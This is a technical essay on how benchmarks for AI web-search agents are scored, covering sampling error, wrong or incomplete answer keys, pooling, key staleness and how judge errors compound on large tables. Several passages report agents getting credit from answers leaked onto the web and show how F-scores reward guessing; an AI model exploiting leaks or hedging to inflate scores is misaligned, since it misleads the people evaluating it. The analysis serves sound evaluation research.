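At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points on a benchmark the size of BrowseComp (1,266 questions) and 3.5 points on one the size of WideSearch (200 tasks). The 95% margin is about twice as large, nearly 3 points for BrowseComp and 7 for WideSearch. If two agents are tested on separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 2.0 points at BrowseComp's size and 5.0 at WideSearch's. Testing both agents on the same questions usually reduces this error, because some questions are hard for both.

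Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions, which is easier to do with short answers. Grading another 1,066 short answers with GPT-6 Sol costs about $5, while another 1,066 tables would each need a complete answer key.

In the earlier example, the judge's mistakes moved the score by 0.5 points, about a third of the sampling error on BrowseComp. More questions reduce the sampling error but not the judge's bias, and the two would be equal at 10,000 questions. Below that number, a benchmark with a judge this accurate gains more from extra questions than from a better judge.

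The formula overstates precision if many questions test the same thing. Haas and colleagues found 119 questions in SimpleQA about when Colombian municipalities were founded. A model trained on one good list of those dates could answer most of these questions correctly, so together they provide much less information than 119 unrelated questions would.

### When the answer key is wrong

A judge that follows the answer key will reject a correct answer whenever the key is wrong, and a better judge with the same instructions would make the same mistake. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that judges inherit gaps in their reference answers, but also cites evidence that they tend to accept too many wrong answers when they have no reference.

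Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions were flawed. One asked when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve, a date on which reputable sources disagree. Another asked when an exhibition showed John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, and the correct answer could be 2014 or 2015.

Haas and colleagues reduced SimpleQA from 4,326 questions to 1,000. They tracked Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score along the way:

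| Step | Questions left | F-score |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Keep one question per source page and remove near-duplicates | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions whose source sites restrict AI companies' use of their pages | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Remove ambiguous questions and those with conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Accept a range of values for some numbers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
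| Remove questions that leading models all got right | 1,000 | 55.6 |

Most of the removed questions had nothing wrong with their answers. The check for ambiguity and conflicting sources removed 145 of the 1,218 questions that reached it, or 12%. That is four times Wei and colleagues' estimate, but the figures aren't directly comparable because Haas and colleagues had already favored questions that three leading models all got wrong. A faulty answer key can make all three appear to fail, so choosing the hardest questions tends to concentrate the faulty ones. The team also corrected some answers and source links, and fixed keys that gave a date more or less precisely than the question required.

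Changing how numerical answers were graded raised the F-score by 1.9 points without removing any questions. One question asks how many people visited Edinburgh Castle in 2018, and the answer key lists 2,111,578. The original grader rejected 2,111,532, which is off by 46. Haas and colleagues allowed a margin of about 5% for very large quantities and about 1% for medium-sized ones, but still required an exact match for small counts. The model's knowledge hadn't changed, but a 1.9-point gain could easily be mistaken for progress from one model to another.

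### Correct answers that the agent didn't work out

A grader can't tell from a short answer whether the agent found it or guessed it. Suppose an agent solves 40 of 100 questions and narrows each of the other 60 to four candidates. If it guesses at random among them, it can expect another 15 correct answers and a score of 55%. Guessing doesn't lower its score when the only grades are correct and incorrect.

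SimpleQA's third grade reduces this incentive but doesn't remove it. With $c$ correct answers, $i$ incorrect ones and $n$ questions not attempted, the F-score is

$$F = \frac{2c}{2c+2i+n}.$$

Wei and colleagues show that guessing always raises the expected score under this formula if the model is at least 50% sure, but guesses with much worse odds can raise it too. One more guess helps whenever its chance of being right exceeds roughly half the current F-score. For GPT-4o, with an F-score of 38.4%, that threshold is about 19%. Wei and colleagues suggest subtracting points for wrong answers instead. If a wrong answer loses nine points and a correct one earns one point, a model must be right on more than 90% of its attempts to score above zero.

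Faulty reasoning can produce a correct answer. In GAIA's question about the acne trial, an agent could open the wrong trial, find an enrollment of 90 there and get full credit. Mialon and colleagues point out that such lucky answers are less likely than on a multiple-choice test, and that people can catch them by inspecting the agent's reasoning. Exact-match grading, however, checks only the final answer.

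Answers can also leak onto the web, where a search agent may find them, and a single line on a page is enough to reveal a short one. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked six medical benchmarks, most of whose questions were multiple-choice, for leaks. They distinguished between search results that pointed to benchmark material, pages with the question or its source, and pages with both the question and the answer.

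On MedMCQA, an older and widely copied benchmark, the main agent found pages containing the answer for nearly a quarter of the questions. It got about 95% of those questions right, compared with 84.4% of the questions where the search results only pointed to benchmark material.

Wang and colleagues say that leaks can inflate a benchmark's overall score by up to 4%, but this estimate is weak. It appears to compare the agent's 24.8% on a set of 149 questions with its 20.8% on those where no benchmark material appeared in the search results. Four points is about one standard error for so few questions, and the two groups may differ in difficulty. On MedQA and MedMCQA, the agent scored higher on the questions where no benchmark material appeared. The evidence that agents use leaked answers when they find them is much stronger than the evidence about how much leaks raise overall scores.

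The known effect of unintended solutions on BrowseComp scores is small. After improving its method for detecting them, Anthropic lowered Claude Opus 4.6's best single-agent score from 83.97% to 83.73%, a difference of three questions. In a multi-agent setup, the new method flagged 11 answers. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the agents still got eight right. These corrections are much smaller than the sampling error, but they cover only the leaks that the method detected.

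Finding leaks takes more work than grading answers. For Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 difficult questions, Anthropic blocked certain sites, had a model review every transcript of the agent's work, and had people read the ones the model flagged. Passing a 100,000-token transcript through GPT-6 Sol costs about $0.20 at its standard short-context rate, or 40 times as much as grading the final answer.

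## What it takes to make a complete answer key

The builders of an exhaustive-answer benchmark have to compile the answer key to each list question and check it for missing items, whereas an inverted question comes with its answer key. They can't search forever, so they have to decide how much checking is enough.

### WideSearch's five stages

Wong and colleagues started with questions from real users and put each one through five stages:

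1. Annotators pick out questions that call for a large table and rewrite them to remove ambiguity.
2. An annotator searches the web exhaustively and compiles the reference table, recording the time taken, the search queries and the number of pages consulted.
3. Several strong language models try the question without tools. If any of them produces the complete table from memory, the researchers discard the question.
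4. The researchers also discard any question that the annotator finished in under ten minutes or with fewer than ten pages.
5. A commercial search agent answers the question, and both the scoring program and human experts grade its reply. If the two gradings are less than 95% similar, the researchers revise the question and its key, then compare again.

The annotator compiles the table in stage 2 and loses all the work on that key if the question fails in stage 3 or 4. A BrowseComp writer, by contrast, can keep the answer if a question proves too easy.

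Stage 5 mainly tests the scoring program. It reveals a row missing from the answer key only if the agent returns that row and the expert recognizes it as correct, rather than marking it wrong because it isn't in the key.

To measure how much work the tasks involve, Wong and colleagues had 30 people complete 100 of the 200 tasks. Two people did each task independently, and the researchers kept the figures from the more accurate one. The average task took 2.33 hours and required 44.1 web pages. Chinese tasks took slightly longer than English ones (2.37 hours against 2.29) and required more pages (48.7 against 39.5).

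These figures are for answering a question once. Making the key took longer because several annotators searched repeatedly, revised the table and checked one another's work. At 2.33 hours per task, one pass over all 200 tasks takes 466 hours, and a second independent pass brings the total to 932 hours. For comparison, Chen and colleagues' students spent more than 400 hours checking BrowseComp.

A complete answer key takes more than a single pass by one person. People working alone, with any tools and as much time as they wanted, got only 20% of the tables completely right, so most keys made this way would contain at least one mistake.

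Wong and colleagues count an average of about 1,470 cells per WideSearch table, so 2.33 hours works out at about six seconds per cell. *DeepWideSearch* (Lan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives a much lower average of 451 cells, which would allow about 19 seconds per cell. Either way, the annotators can't have researched each cell separately. They probably copied most of them from pages that already listed many items, so an omission on one of those pages could easily end up in the key.

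Lan and colleagues avoided much of this work by reusing other benchmarks. For 85 of their 220 questions, they took the answer to an existing single-answer question and asked for a table about it, such as the tournament results of the badminton player Lin Dan from 2010 to 2020. Each question took about 30 minutes to annotate. For the other 135, they kept a finished WideSearch table and made the question harder by replacing a name with a puzzle. Each of these took about 40 minutes, bringing the total to roughly 130 hours. However, the 135 reused tables also keep any omissions they had in WideSearch.

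Jeong gave most of the work to AI agents. One agent searched the web and compiled a table. A second listed the members again from the question alone, and the pipeline rejected the table unless the two lists agreed closely. A further pass looked up the attributes again and dropped any column whose values didn't match. Much of this checking required more than one page, because 201 of the 228 tables have at least one attribute that isn't on the page listing the members. A native speaker then reviewed a sample.

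This pipeline makes it practical to rebuild the tables regularly. But agreement between agents, which Jeong calls a proxy for completeness, is an imperfect one because two agents that rely on the same incomplete page will agree.

### DeepSearchQA's three phases

For DeepSearchQA, Gupta and colleagues started with questions and answers from expert annotators and then checked the answers in three phases. First, three reviewers researched each question independently, without seeing the key. Next, the team compared the reviewers' answers with the original. Finally, where the answers differed, the team updated the key, overruled the reviewer or removed the question as ambiguous. The final benchmark has 900 questions, so the reviewers researched questions about 2,700 times, not counting their work on the questions that were removed.

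Hiding the key from the reviewers is a sensible precaution, because a reviewer who sees ten plausible names may just confirm them instead of looking for an eleventh.

Every DeepSearchQA question also either specifies a date or refers to a static source, such as the 2020 census, so that the answer doesn't change. A well-chosen source also makes it much easier to establish that the answer is complete. For the question about small countries with high measles immunization, a reviewer can download the World Bank's figures for 2023, filter the whole table and be confident that no country is missing. But such a question is a less thorough test of searching the open web than one where nobody has compiled the candidates.

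The three phases didn't catch everything. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues found a DeepSearchQA question about basketball players drafted by NBA teams between 2015 and 2024. The agent has to list those who were born in the first week of August and averaged more than 15 points per game "in a season". The key contained three names, but Sasha Vezenkov also qualifies because of a season in the EuroLeague, a European competition. Any reviewers who assumed the question meant an NBA season would have agreed on those three names. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues kept the key and changed the question's wording to "in an NBA season".

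They found similar faults in Total Recall QA, a benchmark whose answers are totals. One question asks how many of Louisa May Alcott's siblings also had Anna Alcott Pratt as a sibling. The key counted two sisters and left out a brother who lived for two days. Another question asks how many US states meet two geographical conditions, and the key's total of eight wrongly included Kentucky.

Sources can also disagree about the details of an item that clearly belongs on the list. One DeepSearchQA key puts the exoplanet MWC 758 c 520 light-years away, while other documents give about 460, 500 or 650. A table with a distance column would need either a range of acceptable values or a named source.

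### What an incomplete key does to scores

Suppose 50 items meet a condition but the key contains only 40 of them. An agent that returns all 50 has a measured precision of 40/50, or 0.80, because the grader marks the ten items missing from the key wrong. Its recall is 1.00 and its F1 is 0.89. An agent that returns only the 40 items in the key gets 1.00 on all three measures, even though its answer is less complete.

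| Items the agent returns | Measured precision | Measured recall | Measured F1 | True F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| The 40 in the key | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 32 of the 40 in the key | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.78 |

An agent could even miss 18 of the 50 items and still tie with the one that found them all. More generally, if the key contains a share $k$ of the true items and nothing else, a perfect agent gets

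$$\text{precision} = k, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2k}{1+k}.$$

When a key is 95% complete, a perfect agent loses only about 0.03 of F1 but still fails on strict success. On the basketball question, an agent that named Vezenkov along with the other three players would get an F1 of 0.86 but fail on strict success.

Recall is less affected than precision if the key's gaps are unrelated to the agent's. An agent that finds a random 36 of the 50 items will, on average, find 28.8 of the 40 in the key, so its measured recall matches its true recall of 0.72. But agents and annotators often use the same search engines and tend to find the same well-known items. If all 36 are in the key, measured recall is 0.90. So measured recall overstates true recall most when the agent misses the same items as the annotators.

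### Pooling the results of many systems

Search engine researchers have dealt with a similar problem for decades, because to measure recall they need to know which documents in a collection are relevant to a query. In *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*, Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022) explain that people judged every document for every query in the first test collections, which was practical only because those collections were small. Judging a random sample of a large collection doesn't work either, because relevant documents are usually so rare that a sample small enough to judge is likely to contain none (*Searching for Scientific Evidence in a Pandemic*, 2021).

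The usual solution is pooling, which Karen Spärck Jones and C. J. van Rijsbergen suggested in 1975 and the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) later put into practice. Many search systems run the same query, the top results from each are combined into a pool, and human assessors judge everything in it. Anything outside the pool counts as not relevant.

The TREC-8 collection in 1999 had about 525,000 documents and 50 queries, so judging every document for every query would have taken more than 26 million judgments. The organizers instead pooled the top 100 documents for each query from each of 71 sets of results, which required only 86,830 judgments, or 0.3% of the total. The pools would have been about four times as large if no two systems had returned the same document.

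More than 20 years later, Voorhees and colleagues tested how much the pools had missed. They took five new sets of results, three of them from neural networks of a kind that didn't exist in 1999, and 52 old sets that the organizers hadn't pooled. Assessors judged 3,842 previously unjudged documents from the top 50 of these results. Only 158 (4%) were relevant, and 18 of the 50 queries gained no relevant documents.

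Adding the new judgments to the key barely changed the ranking of the 134 sets of results. Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings that equals 1 when they are identical, was above 0.99. The best set's average precision fell from 0.469 to 0.459 because there were now more relevant documents to find. Incomplete keys can therefore rank systems reliably even if the scores are slightly wrong. The key may still be incomplete, since the assessors could only find documents that at least one of the 57 sets ranked in its top 50.

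TREC-8 also had unusually good pools. Thirteen of the submitted sets of results involved human work, such as rewriting queries or searching interactively, and these supplied most of the relevant documents that only one team found. Scores have been less stable on other collections. *Overview of EIREX 2010* (2012) cites earlier research in which systems' scores changed by 0.5% to 3.5% between smaller and larger pools, and by as much as 19% in some TREC-3 cases.

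The same overview notes that reciprocal rank, a common measure, needs only one relevant document per query because it depends on the position of the first relevant result. The pool usually contains that document because it is near the top of at least one list. Single-answer benchmarks have much the same advantage.

Pooling becomes less reliable as collections grow, unless the number of judgments grows too. *TREC Deep Learning Track* (2021) dropped some queries because they had too many or too few relevant documents for a robust test. Pooling also puts new systems at a disadvantage if they find documents that older systems didn't. *Improving the Reusability of Conversational Search Test Collections* (2025) calls the unjudged documents that a new system retrieves "judgment holes", and uses their number as a rough guide to whether researchers can safely reuse a collection.

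Pooling could also produce the key for a list question. Several agents would answer the question, and people would merge the lists and check each item against its conditions. Each check would be quick, but the agents would have to search differently enough to find different items.

Three agents may be too few to find every relevant document. When Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues pooled documents from three agents, they added 3,456 relevant documents to their existing set. Of these, 2,956 (86%) appeared in only one agent's results, and 60 appeared in all three. This low overlap overstates how differently the agents searched, because the documents that were easiest to find were probably in the key already. Several documents can also support the same answer, so a list of answers should become complete sooner than a list of documents. Even so, a fourth agent would probably have added many more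 documents.

Language models can do some of the judging. *CoverageBench* (Samuel, Yates and colleagues, 2026) pooled 22,344 documents from a 2025 TREC task and used a model to check which of them contained the facts that a complete report should include. The model made 686,576 judgments, which would have taken people more than 1,100 hours even at six seconds each.

The model found 72% of the matches that could be inferred from human annotations. Samuel and colleagues then examined 60 of the supposed matches it had missed and found that only 17 were real, so its true recall may be closer to 90%. A cheaper judge makes it possible to check a larger pool, but it can't identify items that no system returned.

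### Estimating how many items everyone missed

Pooling gives no estimate of how many items the pool missed. One way to estimate this is capture-recapture, which ecologists use to work out the size of animal populations. They catch and mark some animals, release them, then count how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. With an answer key, two annotators' lists take the place of the two catches.

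Suppose annotator A finds 40 items and annotator B, working separately, finds 36. They have 30 items in common, so together they have found $40 + 36 - 30$, or 46. B found 30 of A's 40 items, which is 75%. If B was equally likely to find the items that A missed, B's list should contain about 75% of all the items there are. The estimated total is therefore

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_A \, n_B}{m} = \frac{40 \times 36}{30} = 48,$$

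where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the lengths of the two lists and $m$ is the number of shared items. About two items are still missing. There is some uncertainty even if the method's assumptions hold. The standard error here is about 1.7 items, so the true total could easily be anywhere from 46 to 51.

The main assumption is independence, meaning that A finding an item doesn't make B more or less likely to find it. This often fails on the web because search engines show people many of the same pages, and some items appear on dozens of pages while others appear on one. Annotators therefore tend to find the same well-documented items and miss the same obscure ones.

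For example, suppose there are 60 items, 40 well documented and 20 obscure. Each annotator finds 90% of the well-documented items and 10% of the obscure ones. On average, each list has 38 items, about 33 of them shared, and the two lists together contain about 43. The formula gives an estimated total of about 44. The annotators therefore appear to have missed only one item, when they actually missed about 17.

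The estimate can also be too high. If A searches only English pages and B only Korean ones, they will share fewer items, and the formula will overestimate how many are missing. Inconsistent names cause the same error. If A and B use different names for three of their 30 shared items and nobody notices, $m$ falls to 27 and the estimate rises to 53.

A small overlap therefore suggests that the key may be far from complete, but a large overlap is only weak evidence that it is complete. If two lists match exactly, the formula estimates that no items are missing, even if both lists came from the same incomplete page. It is safer to have annotators start from different sources, because any error in the estimate is then more likely to make them search for items that don't exist than stop too early.

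### How keys go out of date

A key that is complete today may be wrong next year. If each of $n$ items has a probability $q$ of changing within a year, and the changes are independent, the probability that at least one of them changes is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

If $q$ is 1%, for instance, the risk grows quickly with the length of the key:

| Items in the key | Chance that at least one changes within a year |
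|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 50 | 39% |
| 200 | 87% |

If each item in an answer key has a 1% chance of changing within a year, independently of the others, then in a benchmark of 200 questions, about two keys would be out of date after a year if each held a single answer, compared with about 79 if each listed 50 items. The 1% is only an assumption, and real rates vary enormously. The date of a 2010 concert will hardly ever change, while an airline's fleet size might change every month.

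The formula accounts for changes to existing items but not for new ones, such as a tenth low-cost airline in Korea. If $r$ is the probability that at least one new item appears within the year, the risk becomes $1-(1-q)^n(1-r)$. For a list of 50 items and an $r$ of 10%, the risk is 46%.

Changes also tend to happen together, as when an election replaces half a council in one day. For the same average rate of change per item, fewer keys go out of date than if items changed independently, but the ones that do have many wrong entries.

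Small changes to the correct list matter most when a benchmark measures strict success. If one of the 50 items has been replaced since someone wrote the key, an agent that returns the current list fails the task with an F1 of 0.98, while an agent that copies the outdated list passes.

A single-answer question can have the same problem if its answer summarizes a list. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues excluded a question about how many times Margaret Atwood has been shortlisted for the Booker Prize. The key's answer was five, but she was shortlisted again in 2019 for *The Testaments*.

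The usual remedy is to fix the date. The WideSearch question about Taylor Swift's concerts covers a period that is already over, and Lan and colleagues put a time limit in every question. Jeong specifies a date for anything likely to change, such as June 2026 for the fleet sizes. A fixed date makes $q$ and $r$ very small, because what was true on that date stays true, apart from late corrections.

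But the evidence can still change. Jeong notes that even dated tables need occasional rechecking if their facts can change, and Gupta and colleagues warn that source pages may change or disappear. By 2028, the airlines' websites will probably show their 2028 fleets, so an agent will need to find old pages to answer the question about 2026. The key will still be correct, but the question will be harder, and lower scores could be mistaken for evidence of weaker agents.

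Fixing the date also excludes some of the most useful questions. Wong and colleagues motivate WideSearch partly with the example of a job seeker who wants every vacancy that fits certain criteria, but they require answers that stay the same over time, which excludes that question. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a search for every semiconductor company with a price-to-earnings ratio below 20 and a presence in Southeast Asia, which DeepSearchQA could include only with a date attached. They leave lists that keep changing, such as the current members of a UK Parliament committee, to future versions.

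A benchmark is much easier to keep current when each question has a single answer. LiveBrowseComp bases each question on one recent fact. To keep a complete list current, someone would have to search for new members, remove outdated ones and check again for omissions before each round of testing.

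## How lists and tables are scored, and how judge errors add up

Even with a complete answer key, a grader has to combine hundreds of marks for individual cells into a score for the table. An error rate that hardly matters for one cell can determine the result for the whole table.

### One table through the grader

Suppose the answer key to the Taylor Swift question had only four rows instead of 533:

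| Date | Concert's English name | Host country | Host city | Host venue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4th February, 2010 | Fearless Tour | Australia | Brisbane | Brisbane Entertainment Centre |
| 6th February, 2010 | Fearless Tour | Australia | Sydney | Acer Arena |
| 7th December, 2024 | The Eras Tour | Canada | Vancouver | BC Place |
| 8th December, 2024 | The Eras Tour | Canada | Vancouver | BC Place |

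In WideSearch's scoring program, Wong and colleagues use a language model to match a reply's column names to those in the answer key by meaning, so the names can differ slightly. For example, "Venue" should match "Host venue".

Next, the program pairs the rows by an identifying column, here the date. When that column contains names, the language model has to match those too. In one table of AI models, for example, it must recognize that "doubao-1.5-pro-thinking" and "Seed-Thinking v1.5" are the same model.

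The program then scores the cells in each pair of rows. Each column has its own test, which can require identical text, a close enough number, an equivalent date, the same web address, or a passing score from a model judge. The judge receives a whole column at a time with a written criterion and scores each cell 0 or 1.

Finally, the program computes three measures. Item F1 counts individual cells, row F1 counts a row only if every cell in it is right, and strict success requires the whole table to be right. With the four-row key, different mistakes have these effects:

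| What the agent returns | Item F1 | Row F1 | Strict success |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 cells correct | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| One wrong venue | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0 |
| A wrong venue in every row | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0 |
| One wrong date | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| One row missing | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0 |
| One invented row added | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0 |
| The venue column missing | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 |

The agent loses five cells for a wrong date but only one for a wrong venue. If it dates the Brisbane concert February 5, the program can't pair that row with anything, so the four correct cells beside the date earn no credit and the agent scores lower than if it had left the concert out.

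The agent also loses the entire row if the language model fails to recognize a correct name in the identifying column. A benchmark's users can't avoid the model by choosing tables with simple cells, because the model also matches the column names and rows. For this reason, EvalScope, a toolkit for running benchmarks that includes Wong and colleagues' scorer, doesn't support grading by rules alone.

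Benchmarks name these measures differently, so Jeong's "Item-F1" is not comparable with the item F1 in WideSearch. Jeong's version measures whether the agent found the right rows, regardless of what it put in the other columns. An agent with one wrong venue would score 1.00 on it, not 0.95. In one of Jeong's results, Item-F1 is 92.8% and Row-F1 is 53.7%, which means the agent found nearly all the members of the sets but filled in many of their rows incorrectly.

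### Extra items and duplicate names

Lists without attributes are simpler to grade. For DeepSearchQA, Gupta and colleagues use Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. It goes through the key and marks each item as found or not found, then lists any answers in the reply that aren't in the key. These marks give the precision and recall, and also place the reply in one of four classes. One of Gupta and colleagues' examples, a request for the planets in the Solar System, can illustrate all four:

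| Class | Example reply | Precision | Recall | F1 | Share of Gemini Deep Research Agent's replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | The eight planets | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 66.1% |
| Correct with extraneous answers | The eight planets and Pluto | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 10.3% |
| Partially correct | Every planet except Neptune | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 13.7% |
| Fully incorrect | Pluto and Ceres | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.0% |

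A reply is partially correct if it contains some but not all of the right items, even if it also contains wrong ones. The 13.7% is the remainder after subtracting the other three classes. Google's Gemini Deep Research Agent had the highest average F1, at 81.9%. That is almost 16 points above its share of fully correct replies, entirely because replies in the two middle classes earn partial credit.

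The choice of measure can also change which agent ranks higher. GPT-5 with high reasoning gave more fully correct replies than Gemini 3 Pro Preview (59.4% against 56.6%, a gap within the margin of error) but had a lower F1 (73.2% against 76.9%). GPT-5 also gave more fully incorrect replies (19.9% against 12.8%), which lowered its average F1.

Hedging puts a reply in the second class if the agent finds everything and adds some guesses. Precision penalizes the guesses, but the penalty shrinks as lists get longer. If an agent returns all $n$ correct items and $m$ wrong ones, then

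$$F_1 = \frac{2n}{2n+m}.$$

If an agent is asked which US states border Maine and answers "New Hampshire and Vermont", it gets an F1 score of 0.67, because only New Hampshire borders Maine. Adding Pluto to a list of the eight planets gives 0.94, and adding one wrong item to a complete list of 50 gives 0.99.

Like SimpleQA's F-score, F1 can even reward guesses that are probably wrong. Suppose the agent has returned $s$ items, $c$ of them correct, and the key has $g$ items. Another item with probability $q$ of being correct raises the expected F1 if

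$$\frac{2(c+q)}{s+g+1} > \frac{2c}{s+g}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q > \frac{c}{s+g} = \frac{F_1}{2}.$$

For an agent with an F1 of 0.80, a guess with a 45% chance of being right is worth adding. Under strict success, which requires a perfect list, adding the same guess lowers the agent's chance of succeeding because the guess is probably wrong.

Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues rule out hedging by failing any output that contains a wrong answer. Their strict measure also requires the complete set, while their relaxed measure accepts any part of it. An agent that returns one correct name out of ten passes the relaxed measure, but an agent that returns all ten and one wrong name fails both. The relaxed measure therefore shows whether an agent avoids wrong answers, but not how much of the set it found.

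Duplicates cause a different problem. Suppose an answer key has four countries, including Czechia, and the agent returns all four but also lists "the Czech Republic". The F1 is 1.00 if the grader counts the two names as one country, and 0.89 if it counts the second name as a wrong answer.

Counting both names as correct would be worse. An agent that forgot Slovakia but named Czechia twice would have four correct entries for a key of four and get full marks for an incomplete list. To prevent this, the grader must count each item in the key at most once.

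The judge in DeepSearchQA meets that requirement by marking each expected item as found or not found. Gupta and colleagues also expect the agent to recognize duplicates, and report that failing to do so inflates lists and lowers precision. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues instead merge equivalent answers before scoring, as do Wu, Nie and colleagues (2026) in *VisSearch-Bench*, a set of 204 web-search tasks that depend on images. An agent that never merges duplicates could therefore lose points on DeepSearchQA but not on these other benchmarks.

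### What a 2% judge error does to a table

Wong and colleagues tested their grader on 200 replies from commercial systems, one for each WideSearch task. Experts marked individual cells against the answer key, and four judge models graded the same replies. Agreement with the experts ranged from 97.8% for ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6 to 98.3% for OpenAI's o4-mini. These figures may be slightly inflated, because the researchers had already revised the tasks on which automatic and human grading disagreed.

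On a single answer, an error rate of around 2% barely moves a benchmark's score. On item F1 the effect is also small. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 2% of correct cells, and an agent returns a perfect table with 100 cells. The judge will accept about 98 of them, so item F1 falls by about two points. To get credit for strict success, however, the table needs the judge to accept every cell. If its errors are independent, the chance of that is

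$$0.98^{100} \approx 0.13.$$

An agent that never made a mistake would therefore score 98% on item F1 and 13% on strict success. With $n$ cells and an accuracy of $p$ per cell, the general formula is $p^n$:

| Accuracy per cell | 20 cells | 100 cells | 500 cells | 2,665 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 67% | 13% | 0.004% | practically 0% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 0.7% | practically 0% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 61% | 7% |
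| 99.99% | 99.8% | 99% | 95% | 77% |

On single-answer benchmarks, wrongly accepted answers partly make up for wrongly rejected ones, but this hardly happens with strict success. If a judge accepts 2% of wrong cells and rejects 2% of correct ones, a 100-cell table with one wrong cell has only a 0.3% chance of passing, because the judge must accept the wrong cell and all 99 correct ones. Judge errors therefore lower strict success for strong agents and do little to raise it for weak ones.

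Real tables should pass more often than 13% of the time, for two reasons. The first is that many cells are marked by rules instead of the judge. In the concert table, the judge marks only two of the five columns, the cities and the venues. A perfect 100-cell table with the same proportions has 40 judged cells, so its chance of passing is $0.98^{40}$, or 45%.

The other is that the judge's errors aren't independent. The judge receives a whole column at once, and the same value often fills many cells. A judge that rejects one correct description of BC Place will probably reject it in every row where it appears. If 100 judged cells contain only 20 different values, and the judge always treats the same value alike, a perfect table passes 67% of the time. Item F1 still falls by about two points on average, but the whole loss falls on a minority of tables.

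Rules can also repeat the same error across many cells. The concert name must match as text, so an agent that writes "Eras Tour" instead of "The Eras Tour" could lose credit for a cell for every concert on that tour. Jeong found that a simple comparison would reject "12,742 km" when the key has "12742", even though the two are equal.

The 13% figure also assumes that the judge rejects 2% of correct cells, but Wong and colleagues report only its overall agreement with the experts. If half the cells in their sample were correct and the judge's only mistakes were rejecting correct cells, it would reject about 4% of them. A perfect table with 100 independently judged cells would then pass less than 2% of the time. If the judge's only mistakes were accepting wrong cells, a perfect table would always pass. Estimating the strict success rate therefore requires knowing the two error rates separately.

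*Breaking the Evaluation Paradox* (2026), a critique of how researchers test exhaustive search, says that language models' grading of WideSearch is unstable because the answers contain so many entities. It also warns that the benchmark's incomplete answer keys may penalize better answers. The agreement figures suggest that item F1 is fairly stable, but they are much less reassuring about strict success.

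A benchmark could correct most of these wrongful failures by having a person review the rejected cells whenever a table fails by only a few. This would take little work, because a judge that wrongly rejects 2% of correct cells would reject only about two cells, on average, in a perfect 100-cell table.

### Whether strict success measures skill or table size

The same arithmetic applies to the agent's own mistakes. If an agent fills in 99% of cells correctly and its errors are independent, it produces a perfect 100-cell table 37% of the time and a perfect 500-cell table less than 1% of the time. To get the full concert table right half the time, it could average no more than about one error per 3,800 cells.

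So a low strict success rate could mean that the agent is bad at searching or merely that the tables are long. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GISA*, provide some evidence on this. They wrote 373 questions whose answers are single items, unordered sets, ordered lists or tables, and tested 12 model configurations and four commercial systems. Claude 4.5 Sonnet with thinking did best overall:

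| Type of answer | Questions | Average number of items | Strict success | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single item | 22 | 1.0 | 63.6% | – |
| Ordered list | 48 | 13.7 | 22.9% | 59.2% |
| Unordered set | 50 | 16.9 | 28.0% | 64.9% |
| Table | 253 | 46.0 | 13.0% | 65.2% |

The item F1 for tables is almost the same as the F1 for sets, but strict success is less than half as high for tables. This would be expected if length caused much of the gap. However, the comparison is imperfect because a table also needs correct headers and row order, and there were only 50 sets.

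WideSearch has a similar pattern. Its Chinese tables average about 2,001 cells and its English ones about 939, and all seven models that Wong and colleagues tested as single agents had higher strict success rates on the English tasks. OpenAI's o3, for instance, scored 7% in English and 2% in Chinese. But the models also had a lower item F1 on the Chinese tasks, so those tasks may have been harder for reasons other than length.

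Length can't be the whole explanation, though. When people completed 20 WideSearch tasks alone, their average item F1 was 82.4%, and four of the 20 tables were perfect, a strict success rate of 20%. The other 16 must have averaged about 78%. If each cell had independently had an 82.4% chance of being right, a perfect 100-cell table would have been practically impossible.

Mistakes therefore come in clusters, since finding one reliable page makes hundreds of cells right at once and misreading the question makes hundreds wrong. Strict success depends partly on skill at finding the right page and understanding the question, but also on luck and on how short the table is.

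Strict success also matters in practice because some people need a table without errors. Suppose a company checks its contracts against a list of banned suppliers. If the list is 99% complete, the company doesn't know which suppliers are missing and would have to repeat the search to find out. Missing entries matter much less to a job seeker who gets 48 of 50 suitable vacancies.

But strict success doesn't quite meet the company's needs either, because it fails a table for a misspelled street address just as it does for a missing supplier. The company would learn more from the share of lists with no missing names, reported separately from errors in the other columns.

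Strict success also separates agents poorly when they fail nearly every task. In WideSearch's multi-agent setup, where one agent divides the work among several others, o3 completed 5.1% of the tables and Claude Sonnet 4 completed 3.6%. With 200 tasks, each rate has a standard error of around 1.5 points, so the difference could easily be chance. Claude Sonnet 4 scored higher on item F1, with 62.2% to o3's 57.3%.

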